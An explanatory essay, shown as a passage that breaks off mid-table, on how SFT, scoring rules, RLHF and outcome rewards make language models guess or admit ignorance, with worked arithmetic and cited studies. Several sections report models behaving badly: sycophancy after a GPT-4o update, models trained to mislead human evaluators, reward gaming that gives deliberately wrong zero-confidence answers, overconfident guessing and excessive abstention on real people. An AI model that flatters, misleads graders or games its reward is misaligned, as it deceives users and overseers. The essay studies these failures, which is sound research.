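To find out why the smallest model was losing old facts, Kaplan and colleagues invented up to a million places and taught it which country each one was in. Some names recombined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Learning a million name-like places lowered its score on held-out facts about real places by 39 points, while learning a million codes lowered it by about 4. The form of the name shouldn't have made much difference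 if the model were losing old facts because it had run out of room or had learned to answer whether or not it knew.

Names that were partly code fell in between. Before any fine-tuning, the researchers measured how similar the model's internal representations of each kind of name were to those of real cities. After 10,000 new facts, the losses followed the same order:

| Invented names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost, in points |
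|---|---|---|
| Codes | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, with two pieces replaced by code | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, with one piece replaced by code | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

They explain this with a simplified picture of the model's memory. Each place *x* has a vector *k*ₓ, and each country *y* has a vector *u*ᵧ. The memory is a matrix *W* built by adding up the pairings of places and countries, and the model's score for country *y* as the location of place *x* is

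*s*ᵧ(*x*) = *u*ᵧᵀ *W* *k*ₓ.

The model answers with the country that scores highest. One training step on a new place *j* in country *a* changes the score of country *y* for an old place *h* by

η ⟨*u*ᵧ, *u*ₐ − *ū*⟩ × ⟨*k*ⱼ, *k*ₕ⟩,

where η is the size of the training step, *ū* is the average country vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how far two vectors overlap. The first overlap sets how hard the step pushes toward the new answer, and the second sets how much of that push reaches the old place. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also nudges Milan toward Greece, because their vectors are similar. After enough such nudges, Greece can overtake Italy. Facts with a narrow lead over the alternatives should fall first, which fits the heavier losses among maybe-known facts.

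The remedy that worked best is self-distillation. The researchers trained the model on known facts for one epoch, froze a copy, and then trained on the full mixture with a penalty for departing from the copy's predictions:

ℒ = ℒ(task) + λ ℒ(distillation).

The first term rewards learning the new examples, the second grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy, and λ sets the balance between them. Training this way cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, against 94.6% with ordinary SFT. Penalties on changes to the model's weights recovered at most about 5 points. When the trainers didn't want the model to learn new facts, they could update only its attention layers, which move information between tokens. The smallest model then learned the question format and about 1% of the unknown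 facts, and kept 93.1% accuracy on the known ones.

### Can the two explanations be separated?

Kaplan and colleagues make a strong case that interference causes most of the forgetting in their experiments. But they count an answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right. A model trained to always name a country would still place Milan in Italy, so this measure can miss learned guessing entirely. Schulman and Goldberg were mainly concerned with questions the model never had the answer to, and Kang and colleagues' evidence on those questions still stands.

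Even for forgotten facts, the contrast between names and codes does not fully rule out guessing as an explanation. A model might learn to guess only when a name resembles those of the invented places. Milan looks much more like Bergadena than like a code, so this narrower habit would also do more harm after training on name-like places. The model's wrong answers could help distinguish guessing from interference. Interference should lead the model to place real cities in the countries of similar invented ones, whereas guessing should produce a spread of plausible countries.

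Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found a mechanism with elements of both. They invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on some of these people in an extra round of pretraining and held others back for fine-tuning. When all the fine-tuning examples for one attribute, such as the subject of study, concerned people who had been held back, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for the people covered in pretraining. Its accuracy also fell on other attributes and on real questions drawn from Wikidata.

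After this training, the model paid less attention to the person's name when answering and relied more on the surrounding words. An answer that follows the wording of a question but neglects whom it is about is very close to a blind guess, even if the model still stores the fact. Dang and colleagues also found that including a few known facts near the end of training restored attention to the name and greatly reduced the errors. This suggests that the model still had much of the knowledge but had stopped retrieving it. Kaplan and colleagues likewise accept that interference may block recall without erasing anything.

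In the same experiments, the harm depended on more than the overall share of unknown facts. Replacing a small part of one attribute's examples with unknown facts did limited damage as long as known examples of that attribute remained. Removing those known examples made the damage much worse. A fine-tuning set with few unknown facts overall could therefore still do harm if they are concentrated in one subject.

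Some confident invention begins before SFT. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained models with 44 million parameters from scratch on invented biographies. As soon as the models began to learn facts about individuals, they became overconfident about people they had never seen. This supports Gao's view that pretraining is itself a form of imitation that leads to guessing. Later fine-tuning on new people quickly corrupted what the models had learned about the old ones, and mixing the old biographies back in helped only partly. Interference appears in very small models too, though these results may not carry over to models thousands of times larger.

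### What each mechanism means for reinforcement learning

Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions, and SFT trains it to answer all 100. If learned guessing is the only harm, it gets 60 right and 40 wrong. A reward that taught it to abstain whenever it would otherwise be wrong would turn all 40 errors into abstentions without losing any correct answers. If interference has also removed 9 of the 60 correct answers, the same reward would leave the model with 51 right answers and 49 abstentions. It would no longer state falsehoods, but it would answer fewer questions correctly than it could before SFT. RL might recover some of the 9, but only those for which the model still occasionally samples the right answer.

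RL can therefore help with learned guessing, although Kang and colleagues got the same change in behaviour by relabelling examples for SFT. Preventing interference means protecting stored facts during training, by leaving out unknown facts, stopping early or limiting how far the model's predictions drift. RL provides some of this protection because it trains on answers the model already produces and often includes a penalty for drift. SFT can also include a similar penalty through self-distillation.

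The harm may also be modest in ordinary fine-tuning, where the data are less extreme than an even mix of known and unknown facts. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of the kind of copied answers that Schulman and Goldberg had warned about. Its accuracy on known facts rose from 82% to 87% over three epochs, then fell to just under 80% after five. The net loss was 2.6 points, or about six of the 229 test questions. With self-distillation, its final accuracy was 85%. The test covered only known facts, so it doesn't show whether training on Alpaca's answers made the model invent more when asked about facts it hadn't learned.

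SFT encourages false answers when it pairs confident answers with questions unfamiliar to the model, and it can damage existing knowledge when training lasts long enough for the model to learn new facts and nothing protects the old ones. The evidence comes mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, although Dang and colleagues repeated key experiments on one with 32 billion. Most of it also involves short questions and a single round of fine-tuning, so the size of either effect remains uncertain in the largest current models, which go through many stages of training. The stronger claim that imitation itself teaches models to invent facts doesn't hold, because SFT on known facts left other well-known facts intact and SFT with suitable labels trained a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacked the knowledge.

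## How scoring decides whether a model guesses or admits ignorance

In Kang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, raising the abstention score from −3 to 0 was enough to make a model abstain on unfamiliar questions instead of guessing. Simple arithmetic explains why, and trainers can use it to choose scores that make a model answer only when it is likely enough to be right.

### The break-even point

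Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*L* for a wrong answer. If the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Abstaining always earns 0, so answering pays only if

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

When *L* is 0, the right-hand side is 0, so any chance of being right makes a guess worth more than "I don't know". A model with no information about someone's birthday should name a date, because it will be right about once in 365 tries and loses no points when it is wrong.

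To make answering raise the expected score only above a chosen threshold *t*, trainers set *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, which gives a penalty of *L* = *t*/(1 − *t*). For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance scores 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model scores higher by abstaining in the second case. A 50% threshold needs a penalty of 1, and a 90% threshold needs a penalty of 9.

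Trainers can get the same effect without negative scores. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give 1 point for a right answer, *t* for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. With *t* at 0.75, subtracting 0.75 from each score and dividing by 0.25 turns 1, 0.75 and 0 into 1, 0 and −3. The confidence threshold for answering depends only on where the abstention score falls between the scores for wrong and right answers. Kang and colleagues give −3 for a wrong answer, 0 for an abstention and 2 for a right answer, so the abstention score is three fifths of the way up and the threshold is 60%.

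The threshold works only as well as the model can estimate its chance of being right. A model that is 80% confident but right 60% of the time will answer under a 3-point penalty and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. Models are also fully confident in some of their wrong answers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a wrong answer is not always a random guess, since models also reproduce common human misconceptions.

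### One training step with eight answers

During training, GRPO compares each sampled response's score with the group's average, without the model solving this inequality. Suppose the model responds to one question eight times, giving one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions.

If right answers score 1 and everything else scores 0, the average is 1/8, or 0.125. If right answers score +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1, the average is (1 − 5)/8, or −0.5.

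| Answer | Number | Right/otherwise: score | Right/otherwise: score minus average | +1/0/−1: score | +1/0/−1: score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | +0.875 | +1 | +1.5 |
| Wrong | 5 | 0 | −0.125 | −1 | −0.5 |
| "I don't know" | 2 | 0 | −0.125 | 0 | +0.5 |

Scoring that rewards right answers and treats all other responses alike discourages "I don't know" as strongly as a wrong answer, making it less probable. Scoring a right answer +1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer −1 makes "I don't know" more probable. Dividing by the spread of scores, as the original form of GRPO does, changes the size of these effects but not their direction.

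Right/otherwise scoring treats wrong answers and abstentions alike within this group, but over many questions it favors a greater willingness to guess, because an attempt sometimes earns a point and an abstention never does. Here, the six attempts averaged 1/6 of a point and the abstentions averaged 0. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models with both kinds of score and found that right/otherwise scoring quickly pushed abstention almost to zero.

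The two scoring methods differ most when the model doesn't know the answer. Suppose it tries a question eight times, answering wrongly six times and abstaining twice. If scoring only separates right answers from everything else, all eight attempts get the same score and the model learns nothing from the question. If a right answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, each abstention scores 0.75 above the average of the eight attempts and each wrong answer 0.25 below it.

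For a group of *G* answers with *R* right and *W* wrong, the score of an abstention relative to the average is

(*L* × *W* − *R*) / *G*.

This is positive when *R*/(*R* + *W*), the success rate among attempted answers, is below *L*/(1 + *L*), the earlier threshold for *p*. When *L* is 1, training encourages abstention if wrong answers outnumber right ones and discourages it if the reverse is true. With five right answers, one wrong and two abstentions, each abstention scores 0.5 below the average. Wei, Yang and colleagues classify any group with an abstention and at least one right answer as one that penalises abstaining, but the group in the table is a counterexample.

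### Scoring stated confidence

Instead of choosing between answering and abstaining, a model can give an answer together with a probability that it is right. Damani and colleagues propose a reward for this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Let *a* be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let *q* be the stated confidence. The reward is

*a* − (*q* − *a*)².

A right answer given with full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

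*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²] = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The term (*q* − *p*)² is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the model scores highest on average when it states its confidence honestly. Its average score is then *p*², which grows with *p*, so it also scores best by giving the most likely answer. Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to a bridge having opened in 1932 and 30% to 1931. Answering "1932" with 60% confidence scores 0.36 on average, and answering "1931" with 30% confidence scores 0.09. Claiming 90% confidence in 1932 lowers the average to 0.27.

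Other rules that favour honest confidence can reward deliberately wrong answers. A logarithmic rule replaces the squared gap with a penalty of −ln *q* for a right answer and −ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. An honest answer then earns *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below about 65%. On such hard questions, the model scores higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns exactly 0. In a toy prediction task in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, a model trained with the logarithmic rule almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so it was nearly perfectly calibrated but had zero accuracy. A model trained with the squared rule was also well calibrated and reached 34.4% accuracy.

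*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the squared rule's success to its penalty never exceeding 1. The weight of the penalty also matters. Doubling it would change the honest reward from *p*² to 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative for any chance below 50%, so deliberate errors would again score higher than honest answers in that range.

This reward doesn't teach a model to abstain. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, labelled with 10% confidence, still earns 0.01 on average. The reader, or software that hides low-confidence answers, has to decide what to do with the guess. Kalai and colleagues note that some readers ignore such warnings. They also reject calibration error as a measure of hallucination, because a model can be well calibrated and always wrong, as the model in the toy task is.

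### Why benchmarks may keep guessing alive

Models still guess, even though a suitable penalty would discourage it. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang blame the benchmarks on which developers compete. They proposed this explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a September 2025 paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, and developed it in their 2026 article. Most of these benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so wrong answers carry no penalty and abstaining never scores better than guessing, however unsure the model is. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and models, and a method that replaces errors with abstentions tends to lower their accuracy somewhat. Separate hallucination tests exist, but there are too few to outweigh the other benchmarks.

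"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers out of 10. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user, which could include "I don't know", should get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors should get 5 or 6. Many benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept wrong answers and so reward guessing even more.

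On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. Scoring by accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher. If a right answer earned 1 point, an error lost 1 point and an abstention scored 0, o4-mini would score about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. An instruction might tell the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a wrong answer loses 3 points. (This penalty is printed as 2 points in the 2025 paper, but the paper's formula gives 3.) Exam candidates similarly adjust their guessing to the marking scheme. The researchers want developers to add these instructions to established benchmarks instead of creating more hallucination tests. Testers could then gradually raise the threshold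 and check whether the model abstains more, a property the researchers call behavioural calibration.

When told that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini cut its abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5%. It answered 21.8% of questions correctly, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2% under the same instruction. Its lower accuracy in the original test therefore came from abstaining more often, not from having less knowledge.

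The researchers also tested four larger models, which newer ones have since replaced. They had each model answer a question twice and abstain if it judged the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated penalty, this reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its net score from 0.05 to 0.28 points per question. With the penalty stated, the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. At a penalty of zero, however, the researchers used a different method, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so this result is weaker evidence for abstaining.

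The same experiment shows that stating the penalty isn't enough. Without the two-answer check, all four models overestimated their chances of being right at penalties of 3 and 9. They scored below zero, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

A test that scores abstentions as failures certainly rewards guessing. It is harder to establish whether this explains why models keep hallucinating, since developers can train with one score and report another. GPT-5-mini is a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though it abstains heavily and loses accuracy by doing so. Later work has mostly accepted the point about incentives. *I-CALM* (2026) repeats it, and *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does not treat fewer answers as a failure unless the corresponding risk of error is also reported.

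Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is limited because users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, and a model has to allow for this difference without being told. A benchmark that always states the penalty for a wrong answer can't test whether a model can do this.

### A model that never abstains

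A reward for abstaining has no effect until the model abstains. If a model says "I don't know" once in 1,000 answers, only about 0.8% of groups of eight answers will contain an abstention. When all eight answers are wrong, they receive the same score and the model learns nothing from them, however large the penalty. One way to deal with this problem, which engineers call a cold start, is supervised training on some "I don't know" replies, as Goldberg suggests. Instructions that invite the model to abstain may also produce enough examples to begin with.

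In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the blogger kalomaze takes another approach, using a reward model with a continuous score to try to stop Qwen3 8B from describing researchers who don't exist. To build training pairs, kalomaze generated some answers normally and others after inserting a note in the model's voice denying knowledge of the person. Kalomaze ranked the hedged answer higher for invented researchers and the confident one higher for real researchers. The note was removed before training, so the reward model had to score the answers themselves.

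Such a model can rank eight answers even if none is an outright abstention. It scores a slightly hesitant answer about an invented person above a fully confident one, so training can favor more hesitant answers. In kalomaze's experiment, the trained model learned to question whether invented researchers existed, though this was an informal test on one small model.

### A model that abstains too much

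Kalomaze's first attempts went too far and made the model more likely to deny knowing real, well-known researchers. The training set contained unequal numbers of real and invented people, and the algorithm maximized the reward. Kalomaze corrected this by balancing the two groups and aiming for the range of scores that good answers normally receive, instead of the highest possible score.

A heavy penalty can cause excessive abstention even in a model that judges its chances perfectly. Take 100 questions, of which the model has a 95% chance of answering 40 correctly, an 80% chance for 20, a 60% chance for another 20 and a 20% chance for the last 20. The expected results are:

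| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 70 | 30 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 66 | 14 | 20 |
| 3 | 75% | 54 | 6 | 40 |
| 9 | 90% | 38 | 2 | 60 |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 removes 16 errors but also 4 right answers. Raising it from 3 to 9 removes only 4 more errors and loses another 16 right answers. The larger penalty may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses, but most people asking about films would find such a model useless.

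An unreliable grader can raise the threshold further. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that exact-match graders may reject a valid answer missing from their list of accepted forms. If a grader wrongly rejects 10% of right answers, a penalty meant to set the threshold at 75% sets it at 0.75/0.9, or about 83%.

Excessive abstention can also be hard to undo. Once a model responds "I don't know" in all eight attempts at a question, every attempt again gets the same score, so the reward doesn't encourage it to try answering, even if it could answer correctly. Trainers therefore have to keep both answers and abstentions among the samples, and track how many correct answers the model loses as its errors fall.

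## Rewarding human approval or correct final answers

Penalties for wrong answers work only if the grader can recognise a wrong answer and scores it below an admission of ignorance. Much of the reinforcement learning (RL) behind widely used chatbots has instead favoured answers that people are likely to approve of (RLHF) or given credit only for a correct final result (outcome rewards). Both methods have made some models less reliable, and sceptics cite these cases against the argument that truthfulness requires RL.

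### How approval becomes a score

RLHF turns human choices into numbers with a reward model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described their version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. Labellers ranked several answers to the same prompt. For each pair of answers, the reward model learned by minimising

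−ln σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂),

where *r*₁ is the score of the answer the labeller preferred, *r*₂ is the score of the other one, and σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the difference into a probability. Truth doesn't appear in this formula. It influences the score only when labellers notice an error and rank the answer lower because of it.

Suppose a model doesn't know when a bridge opened, and can either say so or make up a date. Labellers who check the date prefer the admission, and the rest prefer the made-up date. If 30% of them check, the made-up date wins 70% of the comparisons, and the reward model's loss is lowest when it scores the made-up date ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than the admission. RL then makes invented dates more common, and would discourage them only if more than half of the labellers checked.

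Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to prioritise helpfulness when ranking answers for training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. The reward model predicted just 69.6% of the choices made by labellers whose rankings it hadn't trained on. In AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), Diogo Almeida, an InstructGPT contributor whose company now sells an alternative to RLHF, argues that a reward model can easily detect and penalise expressions of doubt, which pushes the language model toward sounding confident. This is plausible, but he gives no measurements to support it.

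### Did RLHF make InstructGPT invent more?

One reader of Goldberg's essay cited InstructGPT as a counterexample to his argument. Labellers marked whether each output contained made-up information. OpenAI's January 2022 announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, reports hallucination rates, combined across model sizes, of 41.4% for GPT-3, 7.8% for the version with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone, and 17.2% for InstructGPT. The paper reports 21% for InstructGPT. By either figure, InstructGPT's rate was at most about half of GPT-3's but at least twice the SFT model's.

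However, these rates cover only closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a text, in which the answer should contain only information from the input. Goldberg explicitly excluded such tasks because his argument concerns questions that a model must answer from memory. The result is a reason for caution about RLHF, but it doesn't test his claim.

Pooling model sizes is another reason for caution. Ouyang and colleagues combined models ranging from 1.3 to 175 billion parameters because they had too little data to report each size separately in their main results. This average can hide a difference that shrinks or reverses as models grow. Length may also matter, because in a separate test of toxic language the researchers suspected that the SFT model was producing very short or degenerate text. If its summaries were also shorter, they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

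TruthfulQA comes closer to Goldberg's case. It has 817 questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, and the model answers from memory. The table gives results for the largest models, as judged by other models trained to assess the answers. An answer such as "I have no comment" can be true without being informative. The last two columns show what happened when the prompt told the model to give that reply unless it was completely certain.

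| Model (175 billion parameters) | Not true | True and informative | Not true, told to abstain if unsure | True and informative, told to abstain if unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 71.6% | 25.1% | 56.2% | 24.2% |
| SFT | 48.5% | 27.1% | 14.8% | 20.6% |
| RLHF | 24.5% | 75.2% | 5.6% | 58.8% |
| RLHF mixed with further pretraining (InstructGPT) | 28.8% | 68.9% | 39.0% | 31.5% |

On plain questions, both RLHF models gave far fewer untrue answers and far more useful ones than the SFT model. With the instruction to abstain, InstructGPT gave more than twice as many untrue answers as the SFT model, while the RLHF model trained without the extra pretraining text gave the fewest of all. Something about mixing in that text, rather than RLHF in general, seems to have made InstructGPT worse at following this instruction.

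The ranking of the largest models was reversed among the smallest. At 1.3 billion parameters, 70.3% of InstructGPT's answers to plain questions were untrue, against 67.6% for the SFT model. This doesn't prove that the closed-domain rates also reverse, but it makes a single figure pooled across model sizes hard to rely on. Overall, the comparison shows that rewarding approval can increase invention on one kind of task and reduce it on another.

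### Confidence and agreement

Rewarding approval can also weaken the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows that, on a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between the two grew from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 after it. The report doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of SFT, but Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar change in Anthropic's models, which could largely be corrected.

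Another problem is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) examined human preference data of the kind developers use for RLHF and found that agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that supported a user's mistake over a correct one. Selecting answers that a reward model scored highly sometimes resulted in less truthful answers.

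The same problem affected users on a large scale in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, made it excessively flattering and OpenAI withdrew the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they are even less likely than paid labellers to notice a false one.

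### Training models to persuade

RL that optimises for human approval may make wrong answers more convincing without correcting them. Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained models to write programs and to answer questions about long stories, giving an argument for each answer. Human evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge whether an output was correct. RLHF made the outputs more persuasive but no more accurate. The evaluators' false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they accepted as correct, rose by about 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs.

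The story experiment had serious faults. Its code cut every story to 482 tokens during training, although the model could read about 4,000. For most questions, this removed the passage that contained the answer and left the model little choice but to guess. The reward model received none of the story, so it could score only how convincing an argument sounded. When other researchers reran the experiment, the trained model chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

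They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. When they shortened the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy was much lower but didn't fall as the reward rose. They repeated only one version of the story experiment, and didn't repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues reply that busy evaluators can't read long sources in practice either, and that developers with limited computing power often shorten texts.

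The finding is therefore narrower than the paper's title suggests. RL can select for persuasion when the grader cannot check the facts and the model has little ability to find them. A model is in much the same position when it answers an obscure question from memory for a labeller who doesn't look up the answer. But the experiment is poor evidence of the effect's strength in ordinary RLHF, where the grader often has at least some of the relevant information.

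A less widely known experiment in the same paper bears more directly on Goldberg's argument. Wen and colleagues replaced the reward model with a perfect grader, which rewarded an answer only if it was correct and a program only if it passed every test. Accuracy rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, because the new reward did nothing to improve the explanations and evaluators were often unsure about the story answers. Changing the reward while still training with RL was therefore enough to favor correctness over persuasion. The result also shows why a company that wants satisfied users might hesitate to make this change.

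### Paying only for the right answer

Since late 2024, developers have put much of their effort into reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models are trained largely with outcome rewards on mathematics and programming problems, where a program can check the result. This removes the fallible human judge, but a score that treats an abstention as a failure still rewards guessing.

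Early results were worrying. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reported that the company's new reasoning models hallucinated two to three times as often as the older o1 on PersonQA, its test of questions about public figures, which models answer from memory. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates, assuming these cover all the questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Wrong-when-not-right |
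|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 80% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 75% |

Out of every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. It had more knowledge than o1 but was much less likely to decline to answer. OpenAI likewise observed that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false. The smaller o4-mini had the added disadvantage of less knowledge.

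These figures can't show that outcome rewards were responsible, because OpenAI didn't publish the rewards it used and the models differ in size, data and other respects. Some later reasoning models also guess less. In OpenAI's SimpleQA results, GPT-5-mini abstained far more often than the older o4-mini and gave far fewer wrong answers. A reasoning model can evidently learn to abstain, although this comparison doesn't show which change in training made the difference.

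Song and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They gave models mathematical problems that have no answer, for example because a necessary quantity is missing. Standard RL on solvable problems cut the models' refusal rate by more than 80%. If every training problem has an answer, refusing never earns a reward, so training makes the model less likely to refuse even when a problem can't be solved.

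The researchers then made 10% of the training problems unanswerable and rewarded the model for answering those with "I don't know". This restored much of the lost behaviour with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems. It also helped somewhat on factual questions, even though noticing that a problem lacks a number is a different skill from noticing that one has never learned a date. The method required no new algorithm or penalty for wrong answers.

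### Which recipes help

Outcome rewards don't always make recall worse. Yao and colleagues compared a range of reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts on SimpleQA and another test of factual recall, TriviaQA, in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025). The effect depended on the training recipe:

| Reasoning training | Factual accuracy compared with the starting model |
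|---|---|
| SFT on chains of thought, with no RL | Lower |
| RL with outcome rewards, with no SFT beforehand | Lower |
| SFT on chains of thought, then RL with outcome rewards | Higher |

The results are hard to explain by blaming either SFT or RL alone. Many developers use the SFT-only recipe to copy a stronger model's reasoning cheaply. This is a newer version of the practice that worried Schulman and Goldberg in 2023, but removing imitation entirely didn't help.

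Yao and colleagues also identified two behaviors that accompany the errors. A model may repeat the same flaw across several attempts at a question, or it may give an answer that differs from the conclusion it reached in its reasoning. In the worse models, uncertainty also predicted factual accuracy poorly. The comparison can't establish why the combined recipe worked, because the models came from different developers and differed in far more than the order of training. DeepSeek's R1, for instance, was also trained on factual questions and answers, which could have improved its recall regardless of the effect of its reasoning stages.

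### Right answers from invented reasoning

An outcome reward can also reinforce false statements a model makes on the way to a correct answer. A model might misread a document twice, have the errors cancel out, and receive full credit. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, using reasoning models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters that answer questions from a supplied text.

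On questions about news articles, a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters gave answers supported by the text 67.4% of the time, but only 6% of its chains of thought had no unsupported sentences. Many of the unsupported sentences made no difference to the answer. The steps that mattered most were fully supported in 39.1% of cases.

To test whether such errors do harm, Nie and colleagues took questions that the models had answered correctly despite unsupported reasoning, and had GPT-5.2 write new questions based on the false statements in that reasoning. The DeepSeek model gave unsupported answers to 59.5% of these, and a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters did so for 48.8%. These rates are inflated because the researchers kept whichever of five candidate questions produced the most errors in each case. Still, a model that happens to answer one question correctly can repeat the same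 misreading when it answers another.

Training on the final answer alone had mixed effects. Across five datasets, GRPO raised the DeepSeek model's share of supported answers from 66.2% to 77.3%, but its accuracy, measured by word overlap with the reference answers, fell from 44.9 to 38.7 on a scale of 100. SFT improved both measures slightly, to 69.7% and 47.3. Nie and colleagues also report that optimising for the outcome alone increased hallucinations in the reasoning, even though the text supported more of the final answers. The weakness of outcome rewards therefore persisted in 2026, at least in very small models working from documents. The experiment didn't test whether the same happens in the largest reasoning models when they answer from memory.

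### Does this refute the necessity argument?

Goldberg claimed that truthful recall requires RL. An experiment would refute him if it produced truthful recall without RL. Evidence that some RL makes models less truthful doesn't contradict him, because RL could be necessary without being sufficient. Kang and colleagues came closer to refuting him when they used SFT on suitably labelled examples to teach a model to abstain. InstructGPT's SFT model is weaker evidence against him, because its low rate of invention was measured on tasks his argument doesn't cover.

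The failures confirm that Goldberg's fourth premise, that invented answers score badly in the long run, holds for only some rewards. He had in mind a score that heavily penalises wrong answers. Neither InstructGPT's reward nor the standard rewards that Song and colleagues tested did this, and OpenAI hasn't said what reward it used for o3. When researchers changed the reward but kept using RL, behaviour changed too, so the fault in these cases lay mainly in what the training rewarded. A perfect grader made Wen and colleagues' models more accurate, and adding a small share of unanswerable problems brought back refusals in Song and colleagues' experiment.

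Accepting this defence of the argument means admitting that "use RL" was incomplete advice in 2023, when the reward models available to most developers measured approval. A developer who followed it could have ended up with a more persuasive and less cautious model. Blaming the reward for every failure would also make the argument untestable, unless someone can show that a reward aimed at truth succeeds where these rewards failed.

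## Rewarding factual accuracy directly

If badly chosen rewards explain the failures of RLHF and outcome rewards, rewarding truth should work better. Since 2025, several groups have tested this by rewarding models for true statements, admissions of ignorance or honest reports of their confidence. Errors fell in most of their experiments, often by half or more. It is less clear whether the models recalled more facts or mainly made fewer claims.

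### Short answers with an answer key

The simplest tests use questions with a known answer. For TruthRL, Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with accompanying web documents, and tested them on CRAG and three other question sets. One reward gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and another gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else.

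The researchers also trained two supervised versions. The first learned to imitate the true answer to every question. For the second, they sampled 256 answers to each training question and changed the target to "I don't know" if none was right. The table gives averages over the four test sets for the Llama model, with abstentions calculated as the remainder.

| Training | Memory only: right | Memory only: wrong | Memory only: abstained | With documents: right | With documents: wrong | With documents: abstained |
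|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
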